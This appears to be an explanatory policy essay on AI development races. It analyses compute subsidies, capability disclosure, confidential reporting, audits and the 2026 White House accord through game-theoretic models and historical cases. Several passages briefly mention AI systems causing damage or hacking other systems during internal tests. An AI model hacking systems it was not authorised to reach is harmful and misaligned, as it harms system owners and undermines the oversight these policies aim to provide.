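Suppose a government can afford to halve the price of compute for only one of two developers, Alder and Birch. Alder is more productive and gets twice as much performance from the same compute, as in one of Jensen and colleagues' comparisons. Either company can cause a disaster, and the total risk without a subsidy is 10%.

The table gives the risk after each policy, calculated from the model's equations. In these calculations, α and β are both 0.5 and a disaster costs each company a ninth of the prize, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.9. A higher θ means a stronger safety–performance trade-off.

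| θ | No subsidy | Half price for Alder | Half price for Birch | Half price for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.6% | 10.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 11.8% |

When θ is 1, the government should subsidise Alder. The discount relieves some of the competitive pressure on Alder, so it acts more safely. Subsidising Birch instead narrows the gap between the two companies and raises the risk.

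When θ is 2, helping Alder is still better than helping Birch, but helping neither is best. A discount for Birch raises Birch's chance of causing a disaster from 3.8% to 4.5%. Alder still pays the same price, but its chance rises from 6.5% to 7.1% because it now has a stronger rival.

The ranking reverses when θ is 0. Both companies are then fairly willing to invest in safety, and the main danger in helping Alder is that Birch falls further behind. Birch has less chance of winning and so less to protect, which raises its chance of causing a disaster from 5.6% to 5.9%. Giving Birch the discount instead lowers that chance to 4.2%.

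Halving Birch's price also costs the government about a fifth to a third more than halving Alder's, because a closer race makes both companies buy more compute. Spending the same amount on Alder would not change which company is the better choice in any row.

These effects are small, and even a much larger budget may not help much. With θ at 2, a 99% discount for Alder lowers the risk only to about 8%. The same discount for Birch results in a risk of about 13%, which is higher than with no subsidy. Both risks would eventually fall towards zero with still larger discounts, but a real budget is unlikely to cover them.

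The choice also depends on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, Birch's corner-cutting matters less, because Birch usually loses. Even with θ at 0, helping Alder is then better: from the same starting risk of 10%, it lowers the risk to 8.5%, compared with 9.2% for helping Birch. Jensen and colleagues found that under this assumption it is better to help the more productive developer whenever θ is above −1. (A negative θ means that better performance makes safety easier.)

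It seems safer to assume that developers who lose the race can also cause disasters. The hacks that the EU's AI Office was investigating in October 2026 happened during tests, so a company's systems can do damage even if it never wins a race or releases a product.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some evidence that Birch would take more risks as it fell further behind. But nobody in the experiment received a subsidy, and the effect of race position was an exploratory result. After rounds in which both players had been safe, the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move.

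### Helping the more careful developer

Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the company that takes safety most seriously often backfires. A government might consider such a subsidy because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against faster rivals, and the money could make up for this.

"Reducing Risk in AI Races with Taxes, Subsidies and Information-Sharing Agreements" first defines a careful developer as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. In its example, Alder correctly believes that the productivity of safety research, A, is 10, while Birch believes it is higher and so underestimates how much safety work it needs. If Birch's estimate is far too high and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping Alder is better than helping Birch, whatever the other parameters are. Birch would spend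 too little of any extra compute on safety, so the government should try to stop it winning.

If Birch is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising it can be better than subsidising Alder. A subsidy for Alder pressures Birch to cut back on safety, and Alder may not be able to make up for this with its own safety work. A subsidy for Birch relieves that pressure. Alder then falls behind, but because it is more careful, it gives up less safety to compete than Birch would.

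The rule also fails if either company can cause a disaster without winning. Birch could still cause one after losing, so helping Alder win leaves much of the danger in place.

A developer might instead be careful because it fears a disaster more than its rival does, even if the two agree about how hard safety is. Jensen and colleagues modelled this by doubling one developer's loss from a disaster. In one example where any developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the less fearful developer was better at every level of θ. When they made safety research ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, subsidising the more fearful developer became better at high levels of θ. They found no simple rule for which developer to subsidise when they differ in this way.

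All of these developers still want to win, and care about safety partly because they would lose the prize in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer who cared only about safety would be a different case. Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled something closer to this by adding developers who always act safely to a network of competitors. Safe development spread further when these developers had many rivals. This suggests that a government looking for a developer committed to safety to support should also consider how many rivals the developer has.

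A government could avoid some of these problems by attaching conditions to the subsidy. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model by one of its creators, concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety, and suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably be much better. The government would then base the discount on a company's actions, without having to guess its beliefs.

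### The cost of making one company dominant

If the subsidy works by making rivals unable to compete, it also concentrates power. In the earlier example with θ at 2, a 99% discount raises Alder's chance of winning from 63% to 87%. The public would have to accept a near-monopoly on a very powerful technology to reduce the risk of disaster by about two percentage points.

Jensen and colleagues' model counts every outcome without a disaster as equally safe, whatever the winner does with its power. A company that controlled the only very advanced AI might be able to ignore regulators or influence elections. Nationalising the company wouldn't remove the danger, because whoever ran the government would then control the AI and might use it to escape the limits that courts and voters impose.

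Less competition is also safer in other models. Applied to a single company, Gan's equations give the same slow pace as they do for companies under a common rule, because the single company has no rival to beat and bears the whole hazard itself. But a common rule could achieve this pace without eliminating any competitors, so concentration is hard to justify when such a rule is possible.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that giving every company more resources always speeds up development, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical number. Below that number, companies expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence, while above it they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good but race because a rival's disaster would hurt them even if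 they didn't.

In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would spread power among more companies than subsidising only one, though a government would still have to decide who could compete. The researchers also see merit in a public project that puts safety before speed, since it could encourage private companies to be more cautious. A public project avoids choosing a private winner but leaves the government in charge of a powerful system.

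### Favouritism and rivals abroad

Jensen and colleagues assume that the government knows how productive and how careful each developer is, but a company that wanted cheap compute would have an incentive to exaggerate both. Officials might also choose companies for their political connections or the jobs they promise. Nobody could easily prove their choice wrong, because the best choice depends on θ, which nobody has measured.

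Support can also make a company harder to regulate. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that government backing shields AI companies from accountability by making accountability look like a threat to the national interest. The backing also helps make the companies seem too strategically important to fail. Such a company could expect the government to protect it, so a penalty for unsafe development would have less effect on it.

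Foreign governments can respond with their own subsidies. If Birch is in another country and its government matches Alder's discount, both companies pay half price. With θ at 2, matching the discount raises the risk from 10.2% to 11.8%. With θ at 1, it cancels the benefit of helping Alder.

Many governments already support AI projects at home. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the American think tank CNAS, tracks more than 170 national infrastructure and model projects. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. This dependence on American companies might help the United States keep foreign developers from catching up, but it also gives other governments a reason to support alternatives.

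### Which companies governments have favoured

Britain chose particular companies for support in April 2026. The UK government announced an equity investment in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and gave six other startups access to public supercomputers. Its stated aim was to help "strategic national champions" grow and stay in Britain. One of the six, Cosine, received 500,000 GPU hours to train a coding model, as Tarre reported in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026). (A GPU is the type of chip that developers use to train AI.)

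That is enough to run 57 GPUs for a year. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the programme's maximum as one million hours per startup, which would run 114. In June, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) announced twice as much compute for the startups it supports, after more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU hours. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips at once, so this support is far too small to make a British company dominant. Small subsidies to companies that are behind, like these, are the riskiest kind when θ is high, but most of these startups are probably too far behind to put pressure on the leaders.

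Some Chinese cities offer discounts similar to the one in the example. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), Shenzhen covers up to half of compute costs through a programme worth 500 million yuan a year, and Beijing provides 100 million yuan a year to firms that offer large-scale AI model services. Many firms can benefit, so these programmes are closer to a lower price for everyone than to a subsidy for one developer. In Jensen and colleagues' model, such programmes would raise the risk if θ is above α/β.

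In 2026, the United States was considering whether the government should own part of the leading AI companies. OpenAI had reportedly offered it a stake, while Anthropic had not discussed one with the White House (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). A stake is not a subsidy, but a government that owned part of only one competitor would profit if that company won, and might favour it with contracts or lenient rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly considering a plan for all the leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Equal stakes would give the government less reason to prefer one American company to another, though it would still have a reason to favour all of them over foreign rivals.

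## Deciding whether capabilities should be revealed

Unlike subsidies, disclosure leaves the gap between competitors as it is and changes what they know about it, without necessarily giving away any technology. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned how far the Soviet programme had got, but not how to build a satellite. Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb went further, giving Soviet scientists knowledge that probably saved them a year or two.

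A company can usually report how capable its systems are without explaining how it built them. But just hearing that something is possible can help a rival. OpenAI started its work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing only rumours. Whether a government should ask for such reports depends on how rivals react to the news.

### Three states of knowledge

Emery-Xu and colleagues studied that reaction by adding luck to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. The lower the decisiveness, m, the more luck matters. As before, each state has a capability between 0 and μ, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. Enmity is now written η. They compare three cases:

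- **Unknown capabilities:** neither state knows its own capability or its rival's.
- **Private capabilities:** each state knows only its own.
- **Public capabilities:** each state knows both.

The paper considers private capabilities a better description of most real races than unknown capabilities. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, worked in closed cities that most maps left out.

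### How rivals react to the gap

The effects of disclosure are easiest to see when the race is perfectly decisive, so that the better performer always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety is again the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If they are private, the leader cannot respond to a gap it cannot see. A developer with capability x then chooses a safety level of

s = x/(1 + η),

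again up to a maximum of 1.

Under this strategy, the expected loss from cutting safety by a small amount δ equals the expected gain. The loss is δ times the chance of winning, which is x/μ because the more capable developer wins when both use the strategy. The gain comes from overtaking slightly more capable rivals. Performance rises by η/(1 + η) for each unit of capability, so the cut overtakes rivals up to δ(1 + η)/η ahead in capability. The chance of facing such a rival is that distance divided by μ, and beating it is worth ηs more than losing to it. The expected gain is therefore δ(1 + η)s/μ, which equals the expected loss, δx/μ, when s = x/(1 + η).

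Suppose enmity is 0.9, capabilities range from 0 to 1, and Alder's capability is 0.95.

| Birch's capability | Gap | Alder's safety if capabilities are public | Alder's safety if capabilities are private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If Alder learns that Birch is far behind, it can take every precaution. If it learns that Birch is close, it cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.1. Disclosure therefore makes some races much safer and others much more dangerous.

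Secrecy is most dangerous when both developers are weak. If Alder's capability were only 0.38, it would suspect that it was behind and choose a safety level of 0.2. But if it knew that Birch's capability was 0.02, it could choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win.

### Which effect is stronger

To compare the policies, one has to average over all the capabilities that chance might produce. With public capabilities, the risk of disaster is

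η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

as long as μ is at least η. With private capabilities, it is

1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η))

if μ is at most 1 + η, and (1 + η)²/(3μ²) if μ is larger. If capabilities are unknown, both developers choose a safety level of μ/(2η), up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the results for an enmity of 0.9.

| Capability range μ | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
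| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Disclosure slightly lowers the risk when the range is 1 but doubles it when the range is 3. With a wide range, the leader usually has a high capability and can take full precautions as long as it doesn't know that a rival is close. A developer with a capability of 2.5, for example, chooses total safety if capabilities are private. If it finds out that its rival has a capability of 2.41, its safety falls to 0.1.

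At a range of 1.44, the risk is almost the same whether capabilities are public or private. (The condition Emery-Xu and colleagues give would put this point at about 2.8, but it doesn't follow from their own strategies.) Lower enmity favours disclosure at this range. With enmity at 0.5, the risk is 31% if capabilities are public and 36% if they are private.

At every level of decisiveness, risk is no higher when developers know nothing about their capabilities than when each knows only its own. A developer that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, but one that doesn't know its own strength thinks it is as likely to be ahead as behind. This result is hard to turn into policy, because developers need to measure their systems to improve them and make them safe.

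### The effect of decisiveness

Emery-Xu and colleagues also simulated less decisive races, with enmity at 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44. The race is safer with public capabilities if decisiveness is below about 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Above that level, it is safer with private capabilities, though the difference almost disappears again when the race becomes perfectly decisive.

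Luck helps most in the races that disclosure makes most dangerous. Suppose Alder and Birch know they are exactly level. Cutting safety by a small amount δ raises a developer's chance of winning by mδ/4, and winning is worth ηs more than losing. The cost of the cut is δ/2, because each developer wins half the time. Setting the two equal gives

s = 2/(mη).

When enmity is 0.9, each side chooses a safety level of 0.04 if decisiveness is 50, 0.22 if it is 10, and 0.37 if it is 6. If decisiveness is below about 2.2, both sides choose total safety.

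Luck reduces risk less when the race is not so close. With a gap of 0.45 and a decisiveness of 6, Alder chooses a safety level of about 0.6 and Birch about 0.3. Alder is more careful than in the perfectly decisive race, where it chose 0.5, but Birch now wins 29% of the time, so the overall risk falls only from 50% to 49%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure helps early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure what will work, but is harmful in the final stages. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for one ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. It soon spent far more on the project and went ahead with the first test despite remaining safety worries.

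Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Neural networks improve fairly predictably with more computing power, which suggests that decisiveness is high, but this doesn't mean companies know what it will take to build the first system that brings a lasting lead. Developers who wrongly think the race is decisive are dangerous, because they will cut safety for a small gain in performance. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues gave excitement about language models as an example of hype that could lead to this mistake, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has made that example much weaker.

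All these figures assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters too, developers take less care in all three cases, because each gets less of the benefit from its own precautions. In the perfectly decisive race with unknown capabilities and a range of 1.44, the risk rises from 20% to 56% if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's.

### What history and experiments add

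Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private capabilities and a large or small gap. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty represents public capabilities with a large gap. The other three cases are less convincing than they first appear.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is their example of the danger when capabilities are private and the gap is large. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of this build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 such missiles by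 1965, so fear of being behind can't explain most of the build-up.

The case is also easy to fit to the model. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders developed missiles slowly because they knew they were ahead. In the published version, the Soviet leaders instead exaggerated their strength, hoping the Americans would give up.

The Sputnik launch is an example of a race in which capabilities were public and the gap was small. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the launch it hurried, and its satellite test in December 1957 failed before it succeeded in January. This fits the prediction that a developer rushes when it learns that a rival is close. However, a failed satellite launch harms few people, and the race was about national prestige as well as any technological lead.

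South Africa's secret nuclear programme is the example of private capabilities with a small gap. The country assembled its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990 without starting a race. Secrecy may have helped, but the United States and the Soviet Union already had large arsenals, so it is hard to say which close rival would have raced if South Africa had announced its bomb. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop selling South Africa nuclear fuel.

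These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to match the model's predictions, so we can't infer from them how often each mechanism occurs.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some reason to doubt that laggards become more cautious when they can see how far behind they are. Participants who fell behind in its laboratory race tended to take more risks. But all 338 participants always knew who was ahead, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of disclosure. The gaps may also have been too small to make anyone give up.

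A stronger result was that the odds of a participant playing unsafely rose by 80% to 90%, other things being equal, if the opponent had just done so. This suggests that learning of a rival's carelessness can make competitors more careless, even if they learn nothing about who is ahead.

### Why agreements need observation

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, developers choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other's choices. If they can respond, secrecy has another drawback, because a developer cannot safely slow down without seeing whether its rivals have done the same.

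Fudenberg and Koh add hidden capabilities to their model of two firms that can race or keep pace with safety research. Each firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys a system, so a firm can secretly race for the whole lag before the other notices. If safety research advances at half the full speed of development and the lag is a year, the cheating firm builds a lead worth six months of full-speed development. It keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing too.

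Suppose profits respond to each firm's speed as in the earlier example, and firms discount future profits by 30% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's equations then give the longest lag at which pacing can last.

| Yearly hazard of racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | none |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 38 months |
| 20% or more | any lag |

Disclosure therefore matters most when the hazard is high enough for firms to prefer pacing together but too low for them to pace regardless of what their rivals do. Near the bottom of this range, even half a year of secrecy can make pacing impossible. Shortening the lag doesn't guarantee that firms will pace, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

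These figures may understate the harm from secrecy, because in this version of the model, systems cause no danger and earn nothing until a firm deploys them. Real systems have done damage during internal tests, and a company that uses its best unreleased systems for research could extend a hidden lead faster than its rivals expect.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies commit to revealing internal progress, perhaps by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, work inside the company. This would shorten the lag by revealing progress before a product launch.

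But better monitoring can do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If trust is moderate, both can agree to stop at once, even with slow monitoring. Somewhat faster monitoring can break this agreement, because each firm then loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop. Very fast monitoring restores the agreement. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, so firms then need both transparency and some reason to believe that the rival would stop.

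The case for disclosure is therefore strongest when developers have agreed, or nearly agreed, to mutual restraint. If there is no prospect of such an agreement, the one-time race is a better model of their situation, and telling rivals that their capabilities are close can make both less careful.

### Telling a regulator or telling a rival

Public disclosure informs regulators, customers and rivals at once. A confidential report can bring much of the safety benefit without telling rivals that they are behind. In an example from Ding, a fifth of safety evaluations find a dangerous capability, and 70% of the laboratories with such a finding are advanced. A rival speeds up if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that it faces an advanced laboratory, so a public warning makes it speed up. The warning itself lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but the rival's response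 raises it by 4. A confidential warning lowers the chance by only 2 points, because it reaches fewer people who can protect themselves.

Ding compares voluntary public warnings with a system that also allows confidential reports. The last two rows of the table extend the example to mandatory reporting.

| Reporting system | Share of findings that laboratories report | Chance that a public report makes the rival speed up | Change in accident risk |
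|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 21% | 61% | −0.02 points |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 32% | 8% | −0.16 points |
| Mandatory and public | 100% | 100% | +0.20 points |
| Mandatory and confidential | 100% | no public reports | −0.40 points |

Mandatory public reporting raises the risk because advanced laboratories can no longer stay silent. A voluntary warning leaves the rival unsure enough that it doesn't always speed up, but after a mandatory one it knows there is a 70% chance that it faces an advanced laboratory, so it always speeds up. Mandatory confidential reporting avoids this and does best, if the regulator can keep a secret and pass warnings to the people who need them. It would do less well if laboratories responded by running fewer evaluations, which Ding raises as a possibility for mandatory rules in general.

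Confidential reports alone don't solve Fudenberg and Koh's problem, though, because each firm still can't see whether its rival is pacing. An evaluator could tell each company only whether the other had kept to an agreed limit. Alder would then learn that Birch was keeping its promise without getting regular updates on Birch's results.

### What disclosure rules reveal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Those summaries could give the state early warning of a dangerous system, but they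 don't shorten the lag for rivals. New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that transparency can expose vulnerabilities and trade secrets. It recommended publishing general information about risks, but giving details of a specific vulnerability first to those who can fix it. It also said that transparency alone doesn't guarantee accountability. A regulator that receives a worrying summary still needs the power to act on it.

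The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will meet the Act's test for systemic risk. One way to meet it is to use more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training. The Commission must protect trade secrets but also publish a list of these models. Since leading developers passed that threshold years ago, rivals can learn little from the list about who is ahead. They would learn much more if the threshold were so high that only the next generation of models could reach it.

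Since 2024, government testers in the United States and Britain have examined some companies' models before release, under voluntary agreements. This lets officials look for dangers before the public can use a model. But if testing happens shortly before release, the company may already have had the capability for many months, and officials learn about it only near the end of the period between development and release. Officials who want their own country to win the AI race may also use what they learn to encourage faster development.

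According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the audits in the White House accord would be internal and external, with scrutiny by company boards, and the White House was considering making the framework binding. An external auditor could do the job that Fudenberg and Koh propose for an evaluator, but only if it could examine unreleased systems and report its findings outside the company. An audit that goes only to a company's own board gives rivals no more reason to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Under those terms, companies may know more about their own safety but no more about each other's.

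Rival states may have no regulator that both trust with a secret. In October 2026, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). An American company can report to its own government without informing a Chinese competitor. But if the two governments wanted to slow down together, each would need evidence about the other's unreleased systems. Without a trusted inspector, they could get that evidence only by spying or by telling each other directly.

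## Making voluntary agreements between companies work

American AI companies all answer to one government, so they could report to a regulator they all trust. In autumn 2026, however, that government left most of the work to the companies. Only some agreements make racing less profitable, so how much the companies can achieve depends on what they agree to do.

| What companies agree to do | What changes for a rival | What stays the same |
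|---|---|---|
| Share incidents and safety methods | Safety costs less | The gain from arriving first |
| Audit each other's safety | Neglecting safety is harder to hide | The gain from arriving first |
| Publish capability findings | Nobody can stay ahead for long | The gain from secretly holding findings back |
| Limit speed | Nobody may exceed the limit | The gain from secretly exceeding it |

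A company that discloses how capable its systems are shows rivals where it stands in the race. Publishing its capability findings also shows them how to catch up.

### Sharing incidents and safety methods

Leading companies share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models that attackers could exploit, threats such as attempts to misuse the models, and capabilities that could endanger the public. These exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how often companies use the agreement or whether it has prevented any harm.

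A company usually loses little by telling rivals about a flaw. If Birch discovers a trick that defeats the safeguards on most chatbots, Alder can fix its own chatbot without learning how Birch trains its models. A report about a dangerous capability is riskier, because Alder may conclude that Birch is ahead and speed up, as in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. The forum keeps reports from the public, but its members are rivals, so sending this kind of report to a regulator would be safer.

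Companies could also pool their safety research. In Gan's calibration, half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half rises with the square root of the compute it spends on safety. If three companies pooled their research without any duplication, each would in effect have three times as much safety compute and would learn 37% faster. Based on interpolation between Gan's results, this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 63%. It would fall further, to about 57%, if companies didn't speed up when development becomes safer.

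Some safety methods are much easier to share than others. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States helped other nuclear powers, including rivals, to secure their weapons. He argues that the complexity of the technology matters as well as the political will to cooperate. Rivals can share a simple method as a general idea or a document. A complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by working together, and the experts who teach it may reveal secrets about the weapons themselves.

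Permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, illustrate the difference. In 1962, an American official described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of it. Early locks were fairly simple, and Soviet engineers could design their own once they knew the principle. Later locks were built deep into the weapon, so helping another country install them could have revealed how American warheads worked or required that country to reveal its own designs.

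By the same reasoning, AI companies should find it easy to share descriptions of incidents, lists of prompts that defeat safeguards, and tests that each company can run on its own models. A safety method that works only as part of a particular training process is harder to share. Alder's engineers might have to see Birch's code or work with its staff to use Birch's method, and would probably learn something about Birch's capabilities too. Some methods also make a model more useful to customers, so a company that shares them helps its rivals compete.

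Governments have taken a small step in the same direction. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). This is a reasonable place for rivals to start, because describing an incident reveals much less than explaining how to prevent one.

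### Audits and the White House Accord

Companies can check each other's safety directly. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with harmful requests. However, the tests covered models already on the market, so neither company learned much about what the other was building or how quickly.

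The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes a different approach, in which each company arranges its own audits. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

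1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
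4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that turning the four layers into law over time might make sense, but the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding". He said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement.

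Supporters see the accord as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Basu reports that Amodei also called it a start, but that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

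If Alder alone paid for audits and fixed every problem they found, it might fall behind Birch. When every leading American company accepts the same duties, each can be more careful with less risk of falling behind. The auditors would also gain experience inside the companies, which could help them check whether the companies were keeping to a limit on development speed, if they ever agreed to one.

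Critics doubt that self-policing will change much. Robin Jia, a professor, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued for legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself. Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies had already taken, or promised to take, some of these steps, and to that extent the accord gives them good publicity for what they would have done anyway.

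Under the four layers, each company polices itself and doesn't have to show its rivals the results, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Gan argues that even perfect audits wouldn't change how much each company gains by going faster. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed. The model shows that audits are no substitute for a limit on speed, but it can't show that they are useless because it doesn't measure how well they would work.

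### Publishing capability findings

Gan finds that companies would slow down without limit if they all published their capability findings completely and immediately. They would then share one frontier, so any discovery by Alder would move all three companies equally closer to the goal. Alder couldn't raise its one-in-three chance of winning by doing more research, so the companies would no longer be competing.

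Publication also removes the externality. When companies work separately, Alder gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger its research adds. When they share a frontier, Alder's research advances all three companies, but only a third as far as if all three made the same effort. Alder then receives a third of the benefit of earlier arrival and bears a third of the added danger, so it gives them the same relative weight as they have under a common rule.

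In the main scenario, removing only the contest would cut the share of compute that companies spend on capability research from 50% to 0.33%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Full publication would cut the average share to 0.06% and the chance of catastrophe to about 6%, the same as under the common rule when safety spending stays at 5% of compute.

This result holds only if companies publish everything immediately. If they published six months late, a company that used the delay to get six months ahead of two equal rivals would raise its chance of winning from 33% to 44%, according to Gan's formula. With a one-year delay, its chance would rise to 55%. Delays would therefore give companies a reason to go faster again.

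Secrecy has a similar effect. Alder could read everything its rivals published while keeping its own best findings secret, so it would always be at least level with them. Companies might also disagree on what counts as a finding, since a research paper can describe a method without including the code, data and practical experience needed to make it work.

Foreign rivals create a further problem, which Gan leaves out of the model. If American companies published their findings and a Chinese company didn't, the Chinese company could combine the published work with its own. The American companies would then have slowed down while helping a rival to overtake them. If they shared the findings only within the United States, they would have to prevent leaks even though thousands of people at several companies would have access.

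Open publication would also increase dangers that Gan's model doesn't cover. The model defines catastrophe as a failure or loss of control by a developer, but criminals could also use published findings to build dangerous systems. Publication is therefore more useful for explaining why companies race than as a plan for stopping them.

### Slowing down alone or together

A company that thinks the race is too dangerous can slow down without waiting for an agreement, but in Gan's model this reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If Alder cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

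The rivals slow down so little because they are still racing each other. Once Alder has almost no chance of winning, each rival's chance rises from a third to nearly a half. The better odds from arriving another month earlier are then worth about 2.3% of a rival's expected payoff, compared with 2.5% before. According to Gan's equations, the risk would have been about 61% if the rivals hadn't slowed at all, so most of the improvement comes from Alder's own restraint.

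Even this limited response depends on the prize's value, which Gan assumes is three times a company's basic value. If the prize were worth less, a slight slowdown by Alder would make its rivals speed up.

| Limit on capability research | Risk if only one company keeps to it | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit that one company achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute | 68% | 52% | 30% |
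| 5% of compute | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% of compute | 57% | 6% | 27% |

A mild limit on all three companies is safer than extreme restraint by one. The risk is 52% if all three keep to 10%, but 57% if one almost stops and the others do as they like. Companies and politicians are unlikely to accept a delay of more than four years, but a common rule that could delay the finish by at most 12 months would still lower the risk from 75% to 47%.

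Gan's equations also give each company's expected payoff. In the table below, a company's basic value is 100, and the common rule is the 0.06% limit.

| What the three companies do | Alder's payoff | Each rival's payoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 48 | 48 | 75% |
| Alder slows down alone | 38 | 102 | 57% |
| All keep to the common rule | 158 | 158 | 6% |
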